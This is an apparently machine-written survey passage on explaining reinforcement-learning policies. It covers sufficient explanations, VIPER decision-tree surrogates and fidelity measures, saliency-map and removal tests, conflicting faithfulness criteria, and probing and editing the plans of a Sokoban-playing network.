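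| Madumal and colleagues | A chain from the action to a reward, but not that the agent must choose the action | A correct causal graph | Different graphs |
| Bassan and colleagues | The fixed inputs force every action in the run | A correct transition relation | Different inputs may each be enough |

If Yvette had both a pass and cash, either would be enough to explain why she drove straight to the toll gate. A user who saw only "she has a pass" might wrongly conclude that without the pass she would have gone to the cash machine. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, train a program to find many minimal sufficient sets instead of one. The program recovered most of these sets in their experiments, which did not involve explaining policies.

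Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, obtain a single answer by allowing a more flexible form of explanation. They study systems that run forever, such as a program that gives users access to a shared resource. If a user makes endless requests and any one would lead to access, each request is a minimal reason why the user gets access at some point. In temporal logic, a single reason can cover all these requests, namely that the user eventually makes one. They prove that there is always exactly one most general reason of this kind. Their results apply to systems with a known, finite set of states, and checking a reason is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete.

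There is only one such reason because a formula can join alternatives with "or". "She has a pass or cash" would explain Yvette's route in the same way. But Selvey and colleagues chose not to allow arbitrary conditions, because a formula for exactly the states in which the policy makes a decision would not help a user much. *STACHE* also gives a single answer for each state, because it reports the whole connected region in which the action stays the same. A large region may be hard to describe in words, though.

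The stated limits can also affect how many minimal explanations there are. One example is the car that follows the direction on road signs and ignores the distance. If the limits allow any combination of direction and distance, the only minimal explanation of its right turn is the direction. If they allow only the two signs on its actual route, the distance is an equally good explanation, because it identifies the sign and therefore the direction. Anyone requesting a sufficient explanation should therefore specify which states the guarantee must cover.

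For a single decision, every sufficient explanation must include an input exactly when changing that input alone could change the action. An explanation that omits such an input is not sufficient, while any other input can be left out on its own because the remaining inputs together are sufficient. The verifier can test this with one check per input. In the tiny network with three inputs, no input can change the action on its own, so a user who sees only one of the two minimal explanations should not conclude that the inputs it cites were indispensable.

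## Judging a readable substitute for the policy

A sufficient explanation covers one decision or one run. To explain the whole policy, one can train a surrogate policy, often a decision tree, to imitate it. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests on state features, such as "is the battery below 30%?", and each path through the tests ends in an action. People can trace how the tree arrives at an action, but this tells them something about the original policy only if the two behave alike. The same tree can match the original policy well on one measure of similarity and poorly on another.

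### How VIPER extracts a tree from a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER. They wanted policies that a program could prove safe, and trees are much easier to check than networks. *MAVIPER* (2022), which is about tasks with several agents, describes VIPER as a popular way to extract trees. It needs the network's policy, its Q values and an environment to run policies in, and it works in rounds:

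1. Run a policy and record the states it visits. The first round uses the network, and each later round uses the tree from the round before.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all the examples, choosing a state more often if a mistake there could cost more.
5. Train a new tree on this set.

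After the last round, VIPER tests all the trees and returns the best one.

A simpler method, behavioural cloning, trains the tree only on states that the network visits. The tree's first mistake may then lead to a state unlike any in its training data, where it is likely to make more mistakes. VIPER avoids this by running the tree to find such states and training it on the network's actions in them. The idea comes from DAgger, an earlier method that gives every state the same weight. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods while distilling networks into about 40,000 smaller policies. Behavioural cloning produced worse policies than DAgger in simple control tasks and simulated robots.

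VIPER's weight for a state is the difference between the network's value there and the value of the worst action:

$$w(s) = V^\pi(s) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

When the can-collecting robot's battery is low, its worst action is searching, so the weight is 15.25 − 13.99 = 1.26. When the battery is high, its worst action is waiting, and the weight is about 0.70. If the penalty for a rescue rises from 3 to 30, the low-battery weight rises to almost 15 and the high-battery weight stays the same. Training then puts much more emphasis on getting the tree's low-battery action right.

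VIPER weights each state by how much the worst possible action there would reduce the expected return. Waiting on a low battery would reduce it by only 0.52, but the state still gets a weight of 1.26. Some networks have no Q values, and for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability. The weight then depends on how strongly the network prefers one action to another, which may not match how much a mistake would reduce the return.

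The weighting made trees much smaller. In the video game *Pong*, with positions and speeds as features, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also proved a limit on how much return a general version of the method can lose. The proof does not cover VIPER because it requires a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have.

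### Three measures that can disagree

Write $\pi$ for the original policy and $\hat\pi$ for the surrogate, and assume that each picks one action per state. The simplest measure is the share of states in which they pick the same action:

$$A = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big]$$

A second measure weights each state by $d(s)$, the share of time an agent spends there:

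$$A_d = \sum_{s} d(s)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big]$$

The third ignores individual actions and measures the return lost by putting the surrogate in charge:

$$L = V^\pi(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0)$$

For example, a robot might deliver a parcel by walking right through a corridor of ten cells and out at the far end. A delivery earns 10 points, there is no discounting, and a run ends after 100 steps. The surrogate walks right in the first nine cells but turns back in the last one. It matches the original policy in 90% of states but never delivers the parcel, so its return is zero.

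Now suppose a surrogate matches the policy in all ten cells but differs from it in every cell of a side corridor of the same length, which the robot never enters. The surrogate matches the policy in only half of the states, but it loses no reward because those include every state the robot visits. A surrogate can also lose no reward while differing from the policy on the agent's usual route. At the first junction in the road-sign example, left and right lead to the destination equally fast, so a surrogate that turns left where the car turns right earns the same 8 points.

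| Surrogate | Same action, all states | Same action, weighted by the original's visits | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns back in the last cell | 90% | 90% | 10 of 10 |
| Wrong only in the side corridor | 50% | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| Turns left at the first junction | 50% | 50% | 0 of 8 |

The second measure also depends on which policy's visits are used as weights. The surrogate that turns back reaches the last cell at step 10 and then alternates between the last two cells until time runs out. It makes the wrong choice at 46 of its 100 steps, so weighting by its own visits instead of the network's lowers its agreement from 90% to 54%. In VIPER's next round, those 46 visits would all become examples of what to do in the last cell, while the network's own run provides only one.

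Bastani and colleagues prove that lost return is itself a weighted count of disagreements. For a run of $T$ steps,

$$V^\pi(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat\pi}\big[V_t^\pi(s) - Q_t^\pi(s, \hat\pi(s))\big]$$

where $s$ is the state the surrogate reaches at step $t$. Each Q value is the reward for that step plus the expected value of the next state under the original policy. The sum therefore subtracts each of these later values at one step and adds it back at the next. After they cancel, only the original's value at the start remains, minus the rewards the surrogate collects. Steps where the two agree contribute nothing, and neither do ties.

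In the corridor, the mistake at step 100 accounts for the entire loss of 10 points, because the original policy could take over after any earlier mistake and still have time to walk back and deliver. A mistake that looks harmless on its own can therefore ruin a surrogate's performance if the surrogate keeps repeating it.

Bastani and colleagues construct a task to show how badly plain agreement can mislead. The network walks left along a line of states, then steps down to collect a reward. A slightly smaller reward is at the right-hand end. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere on its path except at the step down, and earns nothing. Another that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward, so it is clearly the better choice of controller. For predicting where the agent will go, however, the first surrogate is nearly correct,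 while the second is wrong from the first step.

Agreement per step also looks better than agreement over a run. If a surrogate has a 99% chance of matching the original at each step, and its errors are independent, it matches a whole run of 100 steps with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. To match 90% of such runs, it would need about 99.9% agreement per step. Real errors are rarely independent, because they tend to recur in similar states. An average of 99% could mean that every run contains one error, so no run matches completely, or that all the errors fall in 1% of runs. A supplier should therefore report the share of complete runs that match as well as the share of steps.

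### High agreement with low return, and the reverse

Such conflicts also occur with trained agents. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended SILVER, a method that Li, Siddique and Cao designed for tasks with two actions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) later changed how the surrogate learns. The two papers share two authors, two Atari games and much of their text, so *ReShap* continues the earlier work rather than testing it independently.

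SILVER with RL-guided labelling first reduces each game image to 16 numerical features. It calculates Shapley values for these features in states from 1,000 runs, and sorts the results into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it finds a state whose Shapley values are about equally far from both centres, and treats that state as lying on the boundary between two of the policy's actions. It then labels each of these states with the action the policy takes there, the "RL-guided labelling", and trains a decision tree or a regression model on the labelled states.

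*Ms. Pac-Man* has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the surrogate learns from only 36 boundary states. Nothing guarantees that each cluster corresponds to one action, or that the policy is undecided in the states between clusters. Qian and colleagues dropped this step in *ReShap* and trained on every state the original policy visited. This may improve the surrogate, but the Shapley values no longer play any part in building it. The method is now behavioural cloning, which did worse than DAgger in the comparison by Kohler and colleagues.

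Both papers measure fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action. The table gives the cases where fidelity conflicts most with return. PPO and DQN are the algorithms that trained the original agents. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

| Paper | Task and agent | Surrogate | Same action | Return compared with the original |
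|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao | *Ms. Pac-Man*, PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably lower |
| Qian and Zhao | *RoadRunner*, DQN | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
| Qian and colleagues | *LunarLander*, DQN | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Qian and colleagues | *LunarLander*, DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary task-level measure, with agreement as a secondary check. This makes sense for choosing a controller to land the spacecraft. It is a mistake for judging an explanation, because a surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's return is not doing what the agent does. A return far above the agent's should count against the surrogate as a description, just as one far below does.

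Agreement scores can also make a surrogate look better than it is. In both Atari games in *ReShap*, the agent trained with the A2C algorithm took the same action at every step, so a tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative. The same problem can be less obvious in other tasks. If a car drives straight ahead 95% of the time, a surrogate that never turns scores 95%. Any agreement score should therefore come with the score of a surrogate that always picks the most common action.

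Linear regression was usually the weakest surrogate in *ReShap*. In one *LunarLander* test, its return was −1,471% of the original agent's. It predicts a single number and rounds it to the nearest action, which treats action numbers as quantities and places firing the main engine (2) halfway between firing the left engine (1) and the right (3). Beechey and colleagues objected to calculating Shapley values for action numbers for the same reason. The size of the percentage may also reflect the original agent's return more than the surrogate's, since the ratio becomes extreme when the original return is close to zero.

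Qian and Zhao also ran a study with 30 participants who had training in reinforcement learning. Participants were shown states from *Ms. Pac-Man* and a decision tree, and worked out which action the tree would choose. After four trials, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded response times and counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output. This tests whether people can follow the tree, but participants could score full marks even if the tree never agreed with the agent. Qian and Zhao report that their approach substantially improves human understanding of the agent. The comprehension task cannot support this claim, because it had no comparison group and participants did not have to predict what the agent itself would do.

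*ReShap* describes a study of the same design with 50 participants. Its four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, the features the earlier paper uses to trace a path through its tree. The tree in *ReShap* begins with feature 13 and then uses features 7 and 11 in the published example. The questions therefore seem to be about the earlier tree, so the answers are not evidence about the new one.

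### Is matching behaviour enough?

A surrogate might match every action and lose no return. Researchers disagree about whether it would then be a faithful explanation.

One side judges an explanation by behaviour alone. Qian and colleagues assess alignment "at the decision level", by whether the explanation and the policy choose the same actions in the same states. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found no agreed definition of explainability in the field, but one definition it reports is the degree to which people can consistently predict a model's results. On this view, an operator who can predict every action has everything an explanation could provide. Another advantage is that anyone who can run both the explanation and the policy can test whether they match.

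The other side objects that two policies can act alike for different reasons, then act differently in a new situation. For the car that follows the direction on road signs, a tree that tests only the distance would match both turns and lose no return, but it would give the wrong reason. If a sign were misprinted, the tree could then turn the opposite way from the car.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tested this objection on real networks. The Rashomon effect is the existence of models that make the same predictions but rely on different features. They computed the best policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, and trained 100 networks to imitate it, using the same data but different random starting weights. For each network, a program worked out every state the taxi could reach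 and the probability of each transition. This made the comparison exact, whereas sample runs could miss a rare difference.

Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed all five jobs. Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten state features for each network by how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the network's output. Many of the rankings differed. For example, fuel ranked second and the taxi's x-coordinate third for some networks, while the order was reversed for others.

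The differences in ranking are weaker evidence than they seem. In the rankings that the paper lists, the same four features are always the top four. More importantly, the 82 networks chose identical actions only in the states they could reach, while the rankings average over all states in the training data. Two networks' rankings might differ because the networks choose different actions in states that neither ever reaches, rather than because they rely on different features to choose the actions they share.

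Gross and colleagues obtained the stronger evidence by testing five of these networks on more than five jobs. The table gives each network's probability of completing them all.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

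The task was still possible, since the best policy can always complete even ten jobs. Behavioural cloning on the states reached during five jobs would give the same training examples for all five networks, so it could produce the same tree for each. That tree would match every network perfectly on five jobs, but it could not match all of them on seven.

The experiment doesn't show that the feature rankings could have predicted which networks would fail. Gross and colleagues leave the link between attributions and particular changes in the environment to future work. A useful control would be to check whether networks with identical rankings diverge just as much.

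Gross and colleagues conclude that the same outcomes can have different but equally valid explanations. This is true if the question is how a taxi could complete five jobs. But if the question is why a particular network acted as it did, the other 81 networks are irrelevant, and an explanation that fits one of them may be false of the network in use.

Much of the dispute is about which states count. People who judge by behaviour can include misprinted signs and seven-job shifts in the test, and the differences in these examples would then show up in behaviour. If two policies chose the same action for every possible input, an operator would have no practical reason to care how they differed inside, although an engineer planning to retrain one of them might. But nobody can run a large network on every possible input, so a behavioural test supports a surrogate only in the conditions it covered.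 These should include any change the user expects to meet. Evidence about what the network responds to is valuable for changes that nobody foresees, and getting it requires tests inside the network as well.

A surrogate that passes behavioural tests should be presented only as a description of the policy's behaviour, such as "When fuel is low, this taxi goes to the station." Agreement on the usual routes, however extensive, cannot establish that the taxi goes there because fuel is low.

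### Using the readable policy itself

Using the tree itself as the policy removes the gap between surrogate and policy, so anything proved about the tree holds for the policy. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of *Pong*, in which the player only has to keep a ball from getting past a paddle. The tree had a perfect score over 50 runs. A program then searched for any starting position from which the tree could lose. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree, ran the program again and proved that the corrected tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

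The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers point out that they could not tell whether it had others. A property proved of the tree, or a fault found in it, may not hold for the network. Verifying a surrogate therefore does not prove that the original policy is safe to deploy.

Kohler and colleagues found that more readable policies sometimes achieved higher returns than less readable ones, and that no type of policy offered the best balance of readability and return in every task. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used a network to guide a search for short programs that drive a simulated racing car. The programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and adapted more easily to environments not used in training. Bastani and colleagues object that networks outperform programs of this kind even at balancing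 a pole on a cart.

In the experiments by Kohler and colleagues, the small policies almost always matched the networks in simple control tasks, but did worse on average in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Imitating the networks may cause part of this gap. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), trees perform poorly when the network they copy is hard to approximate with a tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. Both papers support training the tree directly on the task, so that it can find a strategy that suits a tree.

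A tree may also be too large to read. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned about 96% of the network's return. Anyone can follow a single path through such a tree, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep trees are not interpretable, because people cannot do the computations themselves.

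Kohler and colleagues measure the two kinds of effort separately. They rewrite each policy as plain step-by-step code, then use the time a computer needs to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the size of the code as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can do well on the first measure but badly on the second. The results led to conclusions similar to those of user studies, which cost far more to run. But these measures don't reflect what the features mean. For example, the first test in Qian and Zhao's tree for *Ms. Pac-Man* is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, which takes a computer no longer to check than whether a ghost is nearby. Qian and colleagues' trees for *LunarLander* are easier to understand because they test speeds and angles.

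If a small decision tree with meaningful features performs well enough, there is little reason to deploy the network and use the tree only to explain it. The main exception is when a network's past actions need explaining. If a network crashed a delivery robot last week, replacing it with a safer tree may prevent another crash, but investigators still need an accurate account of the network that controlled the robot.

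## Testing whether highlighted features and internal mechanisms are the real causes

To find out whether the taxi goes to the fuel station because its fuel is low, researchers have to change the fuel level and see whether the taxi still goes there. Researchers have changed supposed causes in agents' observations, in the games they play and in the activations inside their networks.

### Removing what an explanation calls critical

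Researchers most often remove whatever an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this test for state features, time steps and training data. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy, and let $\pi_{-K}$ be the same policy acting without the set $K$ of items that the explanation ranks highest. The fidelity score is then

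$$F_K = \eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_{-K})$$

A larger fall means a better explanation, as long as every method under comparison removes the same number of items. The reverse test removes a set $N$ of items that the explanation calls non-critical, and expects almost no change:

$$\big|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_{-N})\big| \approx 0$$

Both tests are worth running. If a driver at a toll gate has both a pass and cash, the driver can still pay without either one, so an explanation based on single removals might list both as non-critical. The reverse test reveals the mistake by removing both at once, which leaves the driver unable to pay.

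Both tests require someone to decide what "removing" means, and the result can depend on that choice. With a 60% charge and six people in the main corridor, the delivery robot takes the service corridor and earns 5 points. If an engineer removes the charge reading by setting it to zero, the robot returns to its charger without delivering the parcel, so the charge looks critical. If the engineer sets it to a typical 70% instead, the robot's behavior doesn't change. A reading of zero means an empty battery, so setting it to zero gives the robot false information rather than no information.

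In video games, researchers usually blur pixels or cover them with a plain colour. This can produce images that never occur in the game, so performance may fall only because the network handles unusual images badly. Marginal averaging has the same problem when it combines parts of different states.

The return can also be the wrong thing to measure. If the engineer sets the robot's headcount to zero, the robot takes the main corridor, passes the six people and earns 5.6 points. This is 0.6 more than it earns with the headcount intact, so the headcount gets a negative fidelity score even though it decided the route. The return rose because the robot had learned to switch corridors too early.

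The same thing happens with time steps. StateMask, a 2023 method that Cheng and colleagues describe, trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this does least harm to the final reward. The steps where it does so count as non-critical. At the first junction in the road-sign example, a random turn doesn't lower the reward, so StateMask would classify that step as non-critical even though the sign fully determines the turn. At the second junction, where a wrong turn lowers the reward, the step would count as critical. An operator can use these results to decide where to watch the car closely, but they don't explain why it turns left.

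StateMask also selects steps by their effect on reward, which is what the removal test measures, so a high score mainly shows that the selection worked. Finding these steps is still useful because, according to the survey, attackers who target just 10% of time steps can substantially reduce an agent's reward. A test of an explanation for an action should record whether the action changes, specify the replacement value, and include random removals of the same size as a control.

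### Changing the game instead of the picture

Saliency maps are images that highlight the pixels with the most influence on a network's output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had based on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. Some were hard to test. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could have disproved this.

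Atrey and colleagues rewrite such claims in the form "certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour." They then change the state of the game and check whether the saliency follows the objects. Unlike with blurring, the game itself renders the new image. They use Toybox, a set of Atari games in which researchers can place every object where they like.

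In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, and saliency maps do highlight the area around the tunnel. To test this claim, researchers slid the whole wall of bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

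In *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Researchers tested this by resetting the score to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were at most 0.274.

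The maps also seemed to highlight nearby enemies, but over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance correlated significantly with its saliency for only two of the five enemies. Both correlations were weak, and they had opposite signs. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. Their *Amidar* result supports the maps more than this conclusion suggests. Changing the score affected how well the agent played, so the maps had correctly identified pixels that influence the policy, although they could not show what the agent used those pixels for. Some of the lost reward may also have come from unfamiliar input, because the score never counts down in normal play. The researchers criticise pixel edits for the same problem. The *Breakout* test measured saliency, not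 where the agent sent the ball. It therefore shows that the maps are not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't rule out that the agent does so.

Bush and colleagues cited this work when they decided not to use saliency maps in their study of planning, and examined the network's activations instead. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues evaluated the tests themselves by applying reliability checks from psychometrics to several scores for saliency maps. They found that the scores did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

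### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask why such measures disagree and how to choose between them. They consider a prediction model with a score $s(x)$, such as the probability it gives to its chosen answer for input $x$. The explanation $e$ is either a list of attributions or a selected set of features. They write each criterion as

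$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with $x$, $\ell$ scores the model's response to each alteration $\omega$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging.

One criterion that fits this form is infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

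In this formula, $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random change to the input. The attributions predict that the score will fall by $\phi^\top I$, and the inner bracket is the actual fall. Infidelity is therefore the average squared error of this prediction.

Two other criteria use only a selected set of features. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the set is deleted, much like the removal test for policies. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when everything else is deleted, and a small fall supports the explanation. The reverse test for policies is a milder version of sufficiency.

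Shanklin and colleagues prove with a small example that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their example, an input has four features and a score of 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the selected set is the two features with the highest attributions.

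| Attributions | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each criterion. The attributions in the top row match the effect of removing each feature individually, so their infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so this explanation does worst on sufficiency. Deleting features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, and so the same low score, which is why the bottom row does best on comprehensiveness.

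None of these results is a measurement error, because the same list of attributions can be read as a prediction of what each change would do, a claim that the top features are necessary, or a claim that they are sufficient. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness requires an explanation to make a true claim about the model's behaviour but does not specify which claim. They recommend that evaluators state their choices of comparison, grade and averaging, and justify them by the explanation's form, the rules it must satisfy and its purpose.

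US lenders must send rejected applicants a letter giving the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the applicant's features. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The short history and heavy use get Shapley values of 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter.

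Shanklin and colleagues say that defenders of the Shapley ranking must explain why a fair division of the score should decide what an applicant reads, but they do not conclude that the ranking is wrong. They conclude more firmly that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the letter has to explain where the application fell short.

### What changes when the model is a policy

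This account applies directly to a single decision if $s$ is the probability of the chosen action, or the gap between its Q-value and that of the next-best action. It fits the usual removal tests in reinforcement learning less well because they measure return, which depends on the environment as well as the policy. Altering one observation can change every state that follows.

Anyone who tests a policy must therefore also specify whether they alter the observation once or at every step, which states they test, and whether they measure the effect on the next action or on the return. The question usually determines which effect to measure. "Why did it take the service corridor?" is about the action, while "Which observations help it earn points?" is about the return. Memory complicates the test because an agent may still remember the headcount from before the engineer hid it. Atrey and colleagues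 warn that their method would not work well for repeated changes to agents with memory.

Shanklin and colleagues find that all their criteria judge explanations against the model's behaviour. This is partly because their formula admits only criteria that compare outputs for different inputs. They mention a rival view, that an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation uses what the explanation describes. No choice of input comparisons can test this, because the test requires changes inside the network.

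### Decoding a plan and rewriting it

The most detailed work of this kind concerns agents that play Sokoban. Bush and colleagues used probes to decode the agent's future steps and pushes. For each square, a probe gives one of five answers: up, down, left, right or never. For each answer $k$, the probe multiplies the 32 activations $g$ at that square by a list of weights $w_k$. Similar probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the original probes were not simply computing the plan themselves.

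To rewrite the plan, the researchers added the weights for the answer they wanted to the activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added "never" along the short route and the new direction at the start of the long one. They tested this on 200 levels for each kind of route, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In the examples they show, the rest of the decoded plan changed along with the agent's route. This suggests the agent formed a new plan rather than just being pushed into a different next move. During training, the plans became readable at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking steps.

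A probe can predict behaviour well without having found anything that causes it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, say that a network causally represents a plan only if a simple model can read the plan from its activations, and changing those activations changes the behaviour to match. Working with difficult levels, they altered the activations $h$ just enough to raise the output of a probe with weights $p$ to a chosen level $\alpha$:

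$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

For each probe, the table shows how well it predicted the future and how often changing its output changed the agent's behaviour to match. F1 is an accuracy score out of 100 that balances false alarms against missed cases. The last column counts a success if any of the alternatives worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Behaviour changed, average | Behaviour changed, best alternative |
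|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The low figure for the agent's direction is surprising, because Bush and colleagues steered the agent using the same concept in at least 90% of attempts. But they altered several squares, step after step, in levels designed to have two good routes, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues altered one square at a time in hard levels, where the activations for the other squares still contained the old plan. A success rate for an internal alteration is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which levels and squares it covers, just as a removal score is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value.

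### Reading the mechanism from the weights

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gave a simpler description of the plan. The network's hidden state consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one value per square. The researchers inspected them all and found 59 that mark future paths. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later go right. They think the earlier probes were less effective because the probes mixed these channels with others that only happened to correlate with the plan.

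They tested this by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current observation. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. When they erased only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the number of other channels, it fell by 41.3%.

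Altering the channels directly changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels. The corresponding rates with probes were 82.5% and 20.7%, so the improvement is clear only for the agent's own movement. The rate was about 99% for channels that hold just the next action, but these lie close to the network's output, so altering them is almost the same as choosing the action by hand and reveals little about the plan.

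Because single channels represent the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could read from the connection weights how the plan grows:

1. The network marks squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Other weights copy each mark to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the pieces meet.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it.
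4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes both stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. A surrogate fitted to the agent's ordinary games would give no reason to expect either result. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

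The mechanism also explains why the agent tends to take the shorter of two routes: the two ends of that path usually meet sooner. The strength of the path channels does not reflect a route's length, and the researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route. Because the agent loses 0.1 points per step, its preference could be mistaken for a choice based on predicted return. That explanation fits most of the agent's behaviour but is wrong about how it chooses.

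It is less clear whether this process counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used "search" only for generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and picking the best, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this. The 2025 paper calls the process bidirectional search and compares the path channels to a value function. The paper shows two complete routes competing at once, but the one with the stronger activation wins, even if it has the lower return. An explanation for an operator should describe the steps without calling them search.

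Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, provide a partial check on the findings of Bush and colleagues. They gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether the network plans. The agents had no access to the web or to the earlier results. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 findings. They were better at decoding plans than at altering them, and never discovered that the network plans in both directions. The language models behind the agents may have been trained on the original paper, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings, so memory is unlikely to fully explain the result.

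### Information that the policy does not use

Explanations often assume that an agent acts on whatever its network represents. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested this assumption with three language models acting as agents in a grid maze and a simulated online shop. They trained linear probes to rank the available actions by how good their consequences would be. In the maze, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in less than 2% of states. In the shop, the probe alone was right in 40% to 44% of states, and the model alone in 8% to 13%.

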